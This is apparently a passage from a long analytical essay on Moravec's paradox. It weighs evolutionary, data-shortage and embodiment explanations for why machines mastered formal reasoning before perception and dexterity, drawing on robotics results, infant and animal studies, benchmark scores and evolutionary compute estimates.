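Researchers have little reason to discuss the top-left box, because programmers solve such problems every day, or the bottom-right, where almost nobody makes progress. If each box held a hundred tasks, how hard a task is for people would have no relation to how hard it is for AI. But if researchers ignored those two boxes, every remaining task would be hard for one and easy for the other. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on, and cannot predict what they will achieve next. Allen Newell, one of the founders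 of AI, made a similar complaint in 1983, calling the idea a myth in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox*.

The history of computer vision is also a problem for the paradox. People cited vision as a standard example of a task easy for humans and hard for machines until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan attributes the delay mostly to the wait for graphics chips, since the main ideas were older than *Mind Children*. He warns that robotics could change as suddenly, so the paradox should not reassure people in physical jobs.

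He argues that Moravec generalised about reasoning from the wrong programs. Moravec had praised systems such as STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains, where the rules are completely specified, but failed in the real world because they lacked common sense. Common sense is usually listed among the things that are easy for people and hard for AI, so if reasoning about open-ended problems requires it, that reasoning is hard for AI too.

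Narayanan considers open-ended reasoning in law and scientific research still unsolved, and suggests two limits unrelated to evolution. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but nobody can give a machine instant, accurate marks on millions of legal arguments. In medicine, a machine may be limited by what people know so far. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities that underlie it.

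### What can be said in reply

Several readers answered Narayanan in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. One objected that the paradox was never meant to cover every possible task. Another said it compares abstractions with physical reality, which contains far more information. The positions of the pieces on a chessboard fit in 32 bytes (64 squares at four bits each), while no practical amount of storage could hold the full physical state of a flower. A third reader pointed out that "hard" has several meanings. Searching the web, for instance, is tedious but easy for anyone who can read.

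These replies support a narrower claim, that machines acquired formal reasoning before they acquired a small child's perception and movement. That claim is true, and tic-tac-toe and share prices are not counterexamples to it. Erdil's version also avoids the circularity, because it predicts difficulty from an ability's evolutionary history rather than from how hard people find it. But the paradox still fails as a general rule about all tasks, for the reasons Narayanan gives.

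Vision is a harder case for this view. It is among the oldest human abilities and has been under intense selection, yet machines learned to label photographs years before they could hold a conversation. Defenders can reasonably reply that labelling photographs is a small part of seeing, and that using sight to guide a hand is still difficult. But they can easily redefine any ability this way once a machine has acquired part of it.

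Astra's ten mathematical solutions in August were real research, and they weaken the position on reasoning that Narayanan took in his January 2026 essay. They weaken it less than it might seem, because software can check a mathematical proof step by step, and his account allows for fast progress where such checks exist. Equal success in law or medicine, where they don't, would be much stronger evidence against him.

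### The shortage of recorded movement

Another explanation for the order is that developers can download text but have to record movement themselves. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives this explanation alongside the evolutionary one. Language models learn from what people write, and nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and hardly anyone could put it into words. Similarly, a violin student can start with written advice but still has to practise.

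Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. By comparison, the largest set of robot recordings reported at the time came to about one year.

Other sources of data have drawbacks. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or even do backflips, but badly for handling objects, where tiny errors in friction or surface shape can make a robot drop a glass. Goldberg favours collecting data from robots as they do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years of sorting parcels.

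Collection has since sped up. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in a single year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take almost nine thousand years. If the amount collected each year doubled, it would take about thirteen years.

Physical Intelligence has some direct evidence that robot data matters. Its researchers took a model already trained on many robot tasks and trained it further on household challenges such as turning a sock inside out and using a key, with under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robot succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. A comparison model with the same kind of general training on images and text, but no earlier robot training, never succeeded. The company was testing its own product, but the difference is too large to dismiss.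 The result is still compatible with the evolutionary account, since evolution could have given people a similar head start.

The shortage of robot data also exposes a gap in Erdil's argument that the brain has better algorithms, which rests partly on machines learning from more data than people do. That is true of text, but the robot dataset Goldberg describes was only about as long as a two-year-old's waking life. The newer figure reported by IBM is much larger, roughly a twenty-year-old's waking hours. Those hours are spread across many machines and tasks, and few are as rich as a child's own exploration, which includes touch in every finger. But if robots keep falling short as such collections grow, lack of data will become a less convincing explanation.

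### Telling the two explanations apart

Comparing mathematics with plumbing cannot show whether an ability's age or the supply of data explains how hard it is to automate, because mathematics is both recent and well documented, while plumbing depends on old abilities and has few useful recordings. Better tests are old abilities with plenty of data and recent abilities with little.

| Ability | Old and strongly selected? | Plenty of data for machines? | Progress so far |
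|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Yes | Yes, from the web | Rapid from about 2012 |
| Walking on four legs | Yes | Yes, from simulation | Good |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Yes | No | Much slower |
| Senior management | No | Little | Too early to say |

The first two rows favour the data explanation. Animals walked on four legs long before primates had grasping hands, so if difficulty depended only on evolutionary age, walking would be at least as hard to reproduce as handling. But robots learned to walk first, and walking is the skill for which simulation supplies good data. Senior management would also test the two explanations. Erdil expects large gains there despite severe shortages of data, whereas someone who thinks data is decisive should expect slow progress until companies record far more of what managers do.

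Another test would compare how much experience people and machines need to reach the same level of skill. If evolution gave the brain special algorithms for old abilities, people's advantage should be much larger in grasping than in recent skills such as Go. Even at Go, people learn from relatively little experience. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, while AlphaGo Zero played five million in training, although it ended up far stronger than any person. An equal advantage in both kinds of skill would suggest that people have a better general learning method, as Byrnes proposes, rather than special algorithms for old abilities. Nobody has yet made this comparison for grasping at matched levels of skill.

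Companies are recording more robot work each year, which is already the most direct test of whether robots mainly lack data or lack algorithms that humans inherit. If ordinary training methods reach human-level handling once the recordings approach the scale of text datasets, data was the main obstacle. If progress stalls well short of human level despite varied and accurate recordings, including touch, the case for inherited algorithms will be much stronger.

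## The view that reasoning rests on seeing and handling

Another group of researchers holds that people reason with abilities that evolved for moving around and manipulating objects, so a machine built without those abilities will eventually reason badly, as Narayanan also suspects. These researchers therefore think the outcome of the robot experiments matters to programmers as well as plumbers, whereas it would matter far more to plumbers if developers could automate reasoning first.

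### Building in evolution's order

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) compared how long different stages of evolution took. He dated single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, mammals to 250 million and the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million. Writing was less than 5,000 years old, under a hundred-thousandth of the time since the first fish. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

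Brooks's *physical grounding hypothesis* states that an intelligent system must connect its internal representations to the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output don't count. He therefore argued that engineers should start with a simple but complete creature and add abilities in layers. He also thought that such a creature would need little internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete.

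His robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its programs never sent one another messages. One program used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with the can. The programs for the arm monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to search. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. As a result, Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it, without needing a plan for doing so.

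Brooks illustrated the argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) with a story about engineers of the 1890s who travel through time, spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747, and go home to build flying machines by copying the seats and windows. He thought that researchers who began with chess and logic were likewise copying the most visible part of intelligence and missing what makes it work.

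He also considered the objection that evolution moved quickly once symbols appeared, so symbols may have been the key invention and AI researchers could start with them. Brooks replied that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That was good evidence about how to build a mobile robot in 1990, but it has little bearing on machines that never have to move. His timeline is also a poor guide to difficulty. By his own dates, about five-sixths of the history of life had passed before the first fish appeared. If time measured difficulty, the living cell would be the hardest part of intelligence to reproduce, yet robots work without cells.

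### The embodied Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge who exchanged messages with it could not tell it from a person. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes an *embodied Turing test* that also covers the body. Its 27 authors include LeCun and several other prominent AI researchers. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes the test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

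Zador and colleagues proposed working up from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates. For each species, researchers would film animals to catalogue their natural behaviour, build a simulated body with realistic bones, muscles and tendons, and compare the behaviour of an AI program controlling that body with the animals' behaviour. To pass, the program would have to cope with new situations as flexibly as an animal and learn from as little experience. They reported that no AI system was close to passing.

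The standard is stricter than engineers need. A machine that built better dams than any beaver would fail, because an observer could tell it from a beaver. Passing would be strong evidence that a machine had an animal's abilities, but a machine could fail and still have useful ones.

Researchers have tried a small version with newborn chicks. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared chicks raised in controlled chambers with artificial agents raised in virtual copies of those chambers. Both saw the same things from the start, so any difference in the results had to come from how they learned, including anything built in beforehand. The agents developed a preference for a familiar object, much as chicks do. But nearly all the chicks learned to recognise the object from new angles, while the agents tended to recognise only the views they had seen.

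Zador and colleagues argued that most of the work in building general AI is matching animals' perception and movement, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They also thought that the language models of 2022 were poor at causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no experience of the world. Since then, language models have advanced to research mathematics, while nobody has built a machine that matches an animal such as a beaver in perception and movement. Matching animals first was therefore evidently not necessary for every kind of advanced reasoning, though it could still be necessary for some kinds.

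### LeCun's case for learning from the world

Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, is the best-known current advocate of this view. He left Meta after 12 years to found AMI, a company that builds *world models*, systems that predict how the physical world will change and how actions will affect it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun raised about $1 billion for the company and argues that a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

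LeCun supports this with a calculation, which the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức sets out in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. It assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each:

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

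Language model: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

The comparison shows that a model's training text is not an enormous amount of data by biological standards. The comparison is a much weaker measure of how much the child and the model each learn, because one second of a child's view is nearly the same as the next, while text is much less repetitive.

In a talk in Paris in September 2026, LeCun said that language models were not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Explaining why in Seoul the following month, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that language had turned out to be easy for machines,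 unlike the real world. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those fields.

That concession narrows LeCun's disagreement with Erdil. Cars and robots are good evidence that language models alone will not produce AI that performs physical tasks at a human level, but they are not evidence about a programmer's job, which LeCun himself considers well suited to language models.

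### Watching and acting

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give a fuller account of how a machine might learn as a child does. They distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Infants learn by observation when, between 6 and 12 months, they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse at telling apart those of other languages. They learn by action when they roll, crawl and wobble their way to walking by trial and error, rather than beginning by imitating how adults walk.

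Learning by observation works well with large amounts of data, but it can't easily separate causes from coincidences. Someone who only watches a room may notice that the light comes on whenever a person enters, but not know whether a switch or a motion sensor is responsible. They could find out by pressing the switch. Learning by action, however, takes a huge number of attempts. A realistic robot or animated figure has 200 to 300 independent ways to move, so random attempts rarely achieve anything. Dupoux and colleagues propose combining the two, using observation to build a compact description of the world and action to test it.

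LeCun's former team at Meta tried a version of this. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting an abstract summary of the missing parts of each clip. Because it doesn't predict every pixel, it doesn't have to guess details such as the exact movement of each leaf. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the summary, using under 62 hours of video from the arm and records of how it moved.

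To use the system, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The program imagines many possible sequences of movements, a₁ to a_T, and chooses the one that minimises:

| predicted summary after a₁ … a_T − summary of the goal picture |

The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. The researchers tested this method on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements. The figures are averages over 20 attempts.

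| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it in place | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it in place | 65% | 10% |

Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements before the researchers trained it further on the same kind of arm, while V-JEPA 2's robot training used only 23,000. The result supports LeCun's claim that watching can replace much of the practice. But the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, and for the pick-and-place tasks they also gave it pictures of the intermediate steps. It had also watched at least sixty times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, so it does not yet learn as efficiently as a child.

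### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Brooks, Zador and LeCun all expect machines to need something from the physical world, but their arguments support different claims:

- **Body:** reasoning needs a body that can act.
- **Inherited concepts:** reasoning needs a few concepts, such as objects, space and agents (things that act for a purpose), that evolution built into people and other vertebrates.
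- **Experience:** reasoning needs experience of the physical world, which could come from a body, from video or from other people's descriptions.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. A machine could satisfy the experience claim without a body, by watching video. A robot with a randomly connected network would satisfy the body claim but not the inherited-concepts claim.

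### Does reasoning need a body?

In an essay in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Brunton argues that embodied systems may be a necessary path to intelligence, because the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent, people and some animals, have bodies. But people and animals also have many other features in common, such as breathing and being made of cells, and these examples alone can't show which shared features matter. Evidence from people who lack part of the usual body is more informative.

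One theory holds that people understand another person's reach or grasp by simulating the movement with their own motor system. Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016) with five people born with no arms or very short ones, who could not have learned to make those movements. These participants recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements as well as a comparison group did. If understanding an action doesn't require having performed it, abstract reasoning is even less likely to require having performed actions.

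The cerebellum, a centre for movement, is a harder case because it contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2015, Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness, where doctors discovered that she had been born without a cerebellum. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven, and her gait was still unsteady. But she could understand speech, and she had married and had a child. Damage to the cerebellum in adulthood can impair planning and language as well as movement, so the region contributes to thought. Her case suggests that the rest of the brain can take over most of that contribution if it has all of childhood to adapt. However, complete absence of the cerebellum is so rare that the evidence comes from only a handful of living people.

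All these people could act on the world with their feet, mouths or voices. They also inherited brains that had evolved to control a human body, and that inheritance might matter even to someone who never uses part of it. So their cases show that reasoning doesn't require hands, but not that it can happen without a body.

Machines can test that. GPT-6 Astra has no body, and it has solved open problems in mathematics. Someone could reply that it isn't acting and so isn't learning as a person does, but acting doesn't require limbs. Dupoux and colleagues define learning by action as choosing actions that maximise:

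E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here s is the state of the world at each moment t, a is the action, r is the reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The state could be a kitchen, a Go board or a computer program. A model that edits code, runs it and reads the error message is intervening in a world and observing the result. The argument that observation alone can't reveal causes is therefore a good reason to let machines act, but not a reason to give them bodies. The claim that reasoning in general requires a body is wrong.

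### Does reasoning need inherited concepts?

Some animals seem to hatch with knowledge of objects. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Chiandetti and Vallortigara let newly hatched chicks become attached to an object, then hid it behind one of two screens. The chicks had never seen one thing hide another, but they tended to search behind the screen large enough to conceal the object rather than the one that was too small. Human infants are also surprised by apparently impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, though they have usually had months to learn. Because birds and mammals are distantly related, many psychologists think vertebrates inherited a few such concepts from a common ancestor.

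In the machine version of this experiment, researchers show a network pairs of videos that are identical except that one breaks a law of physics. They measure the error in the network's predictions and count it as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video. Guessing would be wrong half the time. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports results on the IntPhys test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. When the researchers averaged the prediction error over each video, V-JEPA was wrong in 0.28 per cent of pairs testing whether objects continue to exist, 0.09 per cent of pairs testing whether they move along continuous paths, and none of the pairs testing whether they keep their shape. These results were better than the published human results. When the researchers used each video's peak error instead, V-JEPA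 was wrong in nearly 13 per cent of the pairs testing continuous paths.

V-JEPA learned to predict video without a built-in concept of an object, and even a version trained on one week of distinct footage did better than chance. That is good evidence that a machine can learn at least some of what a chick inherits. But the chicks needed no such footage, and the agents raised in the virtual chambers fell well short of them, so the inheritance may greatly reduce the experience needed without being essential.

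The success was also limited to simple scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more complex and varied scenes and added solidity, the fact that objects can't pass through each other. Most of the models tested scored at or near 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while people were nearly perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) therefore argues that video alone may not be enough. What is missing might include an inherited head start, touch or the chance to act.

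A test that needs inherited concepts but little else would help, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close. It consists of small, unfamiliar games on a coloured grid, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions or language, so players have to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games are meant to depend only on the kind of knowledge that psychologists think people have very early in life, such as knowledge of objects, simple geometry and agents.

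When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same day, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents each game to the model and returns its moves. The lower score came from the standard harness, which the foundation uses for every company's model, and the foundation treats that score as the fair comparison. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model retains from earlier in a game.

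So the same model, with the same concepts, gained 37 points from better handling of its own history. A low score on a test like this doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept of an object, and sceptics who read the March scores that way were probably too quick. The games do leave out much of what an animal knows, since nothing on the grid is slippery, heavy or fragile. But the scores count strongly against the idea that a machine must inherit these concepts in order to reason with them. A weaker claim survives, that a machine needs something that serves the same function, which it can acquire by learning.

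### Does reasoning need experience of the physical world?

Not all reasoning rests on seeing and handling. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go with no information about the physical world. But Go is fully defined by a short list of rules, whereas deciding whether a witness is lying about where he was standing, or whether a new kitchen will fit, depends on facts about the world that no such list contains.

Everyone grows up with some experience, so human cases can show only whether one source of it can replace another. People born blind receive almost none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around, and some become mathematicians or lawyers. Touch and hearing provide part of what they miss, but in everyday life nobody learns the shape of an elephant by touch.

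In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked sighted adults and adults born blind to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. Colour is the easiest of these features to put into words, so the blind adults should have known it best if they had simply memorised what sighted people told them. The pattern of their answers suggested that they were working out appearance from other knowledge, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Language had given them enough to make useful inferences about things they had never perceived.

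This supports a reply to Brooks and LeCun. The people who wrote the text on which language models train had bodies. They recorded that glass breaks, that wet floors are slippery and that a sofa may not fit round the corner of a staircase. A model that learns from their writing gets their experience second-hand, including the results of many experiments it never performed. On this account, Brooks was wrong to dismiss typed input as ungrounded, because the people who typed it had working senses.

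Researchers can measure how much of the experience text conveys. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings covered emotion, abstractness, how far people experience the thing through each sense, and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that have little to do with the body, less close on the senses, and least close on action. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual features. Text therefore seems to carry a lot of what people think about things, less of how things look and feel, and least of how to handle them.

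Adding images did not solve the problem at once. *MMSI-Bench* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 multiple-choice questions that each require combining information from several pictures, for example to work out how a camera moved between two photographs of a room. People scored 97 per cent. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, scored about 40 per cent, and the best freely available model scored about 30 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. An earlier study, *Thinking in Space* (2024), asked models about rooms shown to them on video. Prompting the models to reason step by step in words did not improve their answers overall, but having them map the room first made them better at judging distances.

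These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a model that can complete ARC-AGI-3 would probably do much better on both tests. The failures are still informative, because o3 was already very good at mathematics and programming despite its weak spatial reasoning. If all reasoning rested on seeing and handling, a model this weak at spatial reasoning should have been poor at everything.

So only the experience claim holds up, and in a limited form. Reasoning about the physical world needs information that somebody or something collected from it, but the reasoner doesn't have to collect it directly, and text is enough for a surprising range of subjects. The claim holds up partly because it is so weak. Every language model is trained on text written by people with bodies, so its successes can't show that second-hand experience is unnecessary.

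A stronger version of this view is that first-hand experience improves reasoning about everything, including law and mathematics. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same text, also giving one a large amount of video and robot data, and using the same total computation for each. If the model with the extra data were better only at questions about rooms, tools and movement, developers who want an artificial programmer could leave out most of what Brooks thought came first. In 2025, Brooks was still warning that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from video without a sense of touch.

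## How much of evolution's work, and of the brain, is at stake

Leaving out vision and dexterity saves developers a lot only if reproducing those abilities would take a lot of work or computation. Developers could estimate this from how much of evolution's search went into the abilities or from how much of the brain they occupy. The two estimates can be very different, since a circuit may need little computation to run but take a very long time to discover.

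### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing it would take to produce human-level intelligence by simulating evolution, with creatures that mutate, compete and reproduce. Selection depends on how animals with different brains fare in life, so their estimate starts from the number of neurons the simulation would have to run. About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly (a deliberately generous figure), insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25.

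Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To replay a billion years in one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life, so it needs:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s for one neuron

| Neuron model | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons modelled in groups | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 |
| Simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
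| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Many compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. It looks like a slip, and correcting it strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate they would reach 10^31 in about 100 years and 10^34 in about 120.

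A year at 10^34 FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, about 3 × 10^17 times the 10^24 FLOP of a thirty-year human life. This is why Cotra's evolution anchor, a later estimate of the same kind, is so much higher than an anchor based on one lifetime.

### What an engineer could skip

Shulman and Bostrom think that much of evolution's work is irrelevant to building an intelligent machine. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. A great deal of selection also went into the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Even where intelligence was useful, it had drawbacks, such as a brain that needed more energy and a longer childhood, and in a dangerous place an animal might die before its learning became useful. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and set gradually harder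 tests.

They could also choose which kind of intelligence to select for. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of very fast reactions or a highly optimised visual system. This could save a lot of computing because the computer has to simulate the environment too. A computer needs only symbols and rules for combining them to test whether a program can prove a theorem, but it must simulate light, foliage, skin and friction to test whether a program can find ripe fruit among leaves and pick it without crushing it. Using real robots would avoid the simulation, but they would have to operate in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom calculate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

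They cannot say how much all these shortcuts would save together, and mention 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. The supercomputer El Capitan, at about 10^18 FLOP/s, is 16 orders of magnitude short of the corrected lower figure and 26 short of the upper one. A saving of 5 or 10 would leave even the lower figure out of reach, while a saving of 25 would bring nearly all of the range within reach. Because the total is so uncertain, nobody can say what share of it would come from skipping vision and dexterity.

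The saving also depends on whether abilities such as vision and dexterity must be reproduced, which is the question it was supposed to help answer. If Brooks is right that reasoning grows out of coping with the physical world, creatures that evolved in an environment of theorems would become good at theorems and little else, and engineers would need the more computationally demanding environment after all. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment is unlikely to imitate nature closely. That seems right, but a simpler environment could still contain objects to see and handle.

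### Why human evolution proves less than it seems to

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. Their argument assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. If human-level intelligence appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the people on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. This is an observation selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome.

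In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats. People could easily have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth is a sign that it is not absurdly hard to evolve. But nobody could have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people to create, ten for heads and a thousand for tails, and each wakes in a numbered room. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, they should reason as if each were a random pick from everyone who exists. Waking up is then no evidence about how the coin landed. But anyone who learns they are in rooms 1 to 10 should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everybody would be in those rooms after heads and only one person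 in a hundred after tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. Waking up then makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, and finding a low room number makes the odds even again.

Under the second assumption, the argument from evolution is almost impossible to refute. The universe contains vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolves easily, so we should be nearly certain that intelligence does evolve easily, whatever biologists discover. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will find this too strong. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. An argument that biological evidence can hardly affect is a poor basis for a forecast, so the first assumption is more useful here. Under that assumption, the argument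 needs evidence that the selection effect could not have produced, such as abilities that evolved more than once.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The last ancestor that people share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses remember, communicate by sight and use tools. The human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from the human one about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and one review cited by Shulman and Bostrom rates them as comparable to the great apes.

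People could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect doesn't explain them. They are good evidence that learning, memory and tool use are not very hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system. The evidence is even stronger for sight. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times.

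By this measure, seeing and handling things look easy and human reasoning looks hard, the reverse of Moravec's order. But convergent evolution shows how easily an ability first evolves, whereas Moravec and Erdil are concerned with how much evolution refined it afterwards. Flatworms and monkeys both have vision, but only the monkey's would be good enough for plumbing.

Even given these animals, intelligence could still be very hard to evolve, for two reasons. Their brains may work on principles that don't extend to human reasoning, just as a chess program can't use its skill for anything else. Or the wormlike ancestor may already have had some rare and lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Eyes are a precedent, because even those that evolved separately use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes.

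The fact that only one living species reasons at the human level doesn't prove much either. Humans have driven many species to extinction, including every other hominid, and now occupy the niche that another clever toolmaking species might have filled.

### What the timing shows

The dates of evolutionary events provide separate evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use a model in which a *hard step* is a necessary development that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. They borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the easy locks open quickly and the hard ones all take about the same time, even if one would normally take ten hours and another a million years.

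On planets that complete n hard steps in time, the chance of finishing within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. People appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's, so for seven hard steps:

0.8^7 = 0.21

Seven hard steps would therefore be a little surprising but possible. With twenty, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. In the model, hard steps also fall roughly evenly across the available time. The 6 million years since people and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor are only about a thousandth of Earth's habitable period, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in that time.

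One hard step could still be a very large obstacle, because a step that normally takes ten billion years looks the same in the model as one that takes ten trillion. Mills and colleagues dispute the model, proposing that no step was intrinsically improbable and that people appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the original model, partly because rare intelligence would explain why nobody has seen aliens. Both accounts make it unlikely that the path from ape to human contained a long series of improbable events.

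### From ape to human

Brain anatomy also suggests that the last step was short. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reviews her laboratory's cell counts, made by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension. In rodents, larger brains have more widely spaced neurons, so brain size increases faster than the number of neurons. Primates pack their neurons more densely, so some monkeys have more neurons than a capybara, a giant rodent with a larger brain. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain.

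People have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and gorillas, a considerable but not enormous increase. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for people and estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The increase may not have needed much new genetic information, because even a genome with little room to specify new wiring could hold an instruction to keep growing. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the brain's large size by prolonging growth before birth.

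Other researchers think the human brain differs in more than size. According to *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up 28.5 per cent of the neocortex in people and 11.3 per cent in macaques. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that a later study directed by Herculano-Houzel found that the prefrontal region has the same share of neurons and of volume in people as in other primates. Such different results suggest that the two sides draw the region's borders differently.

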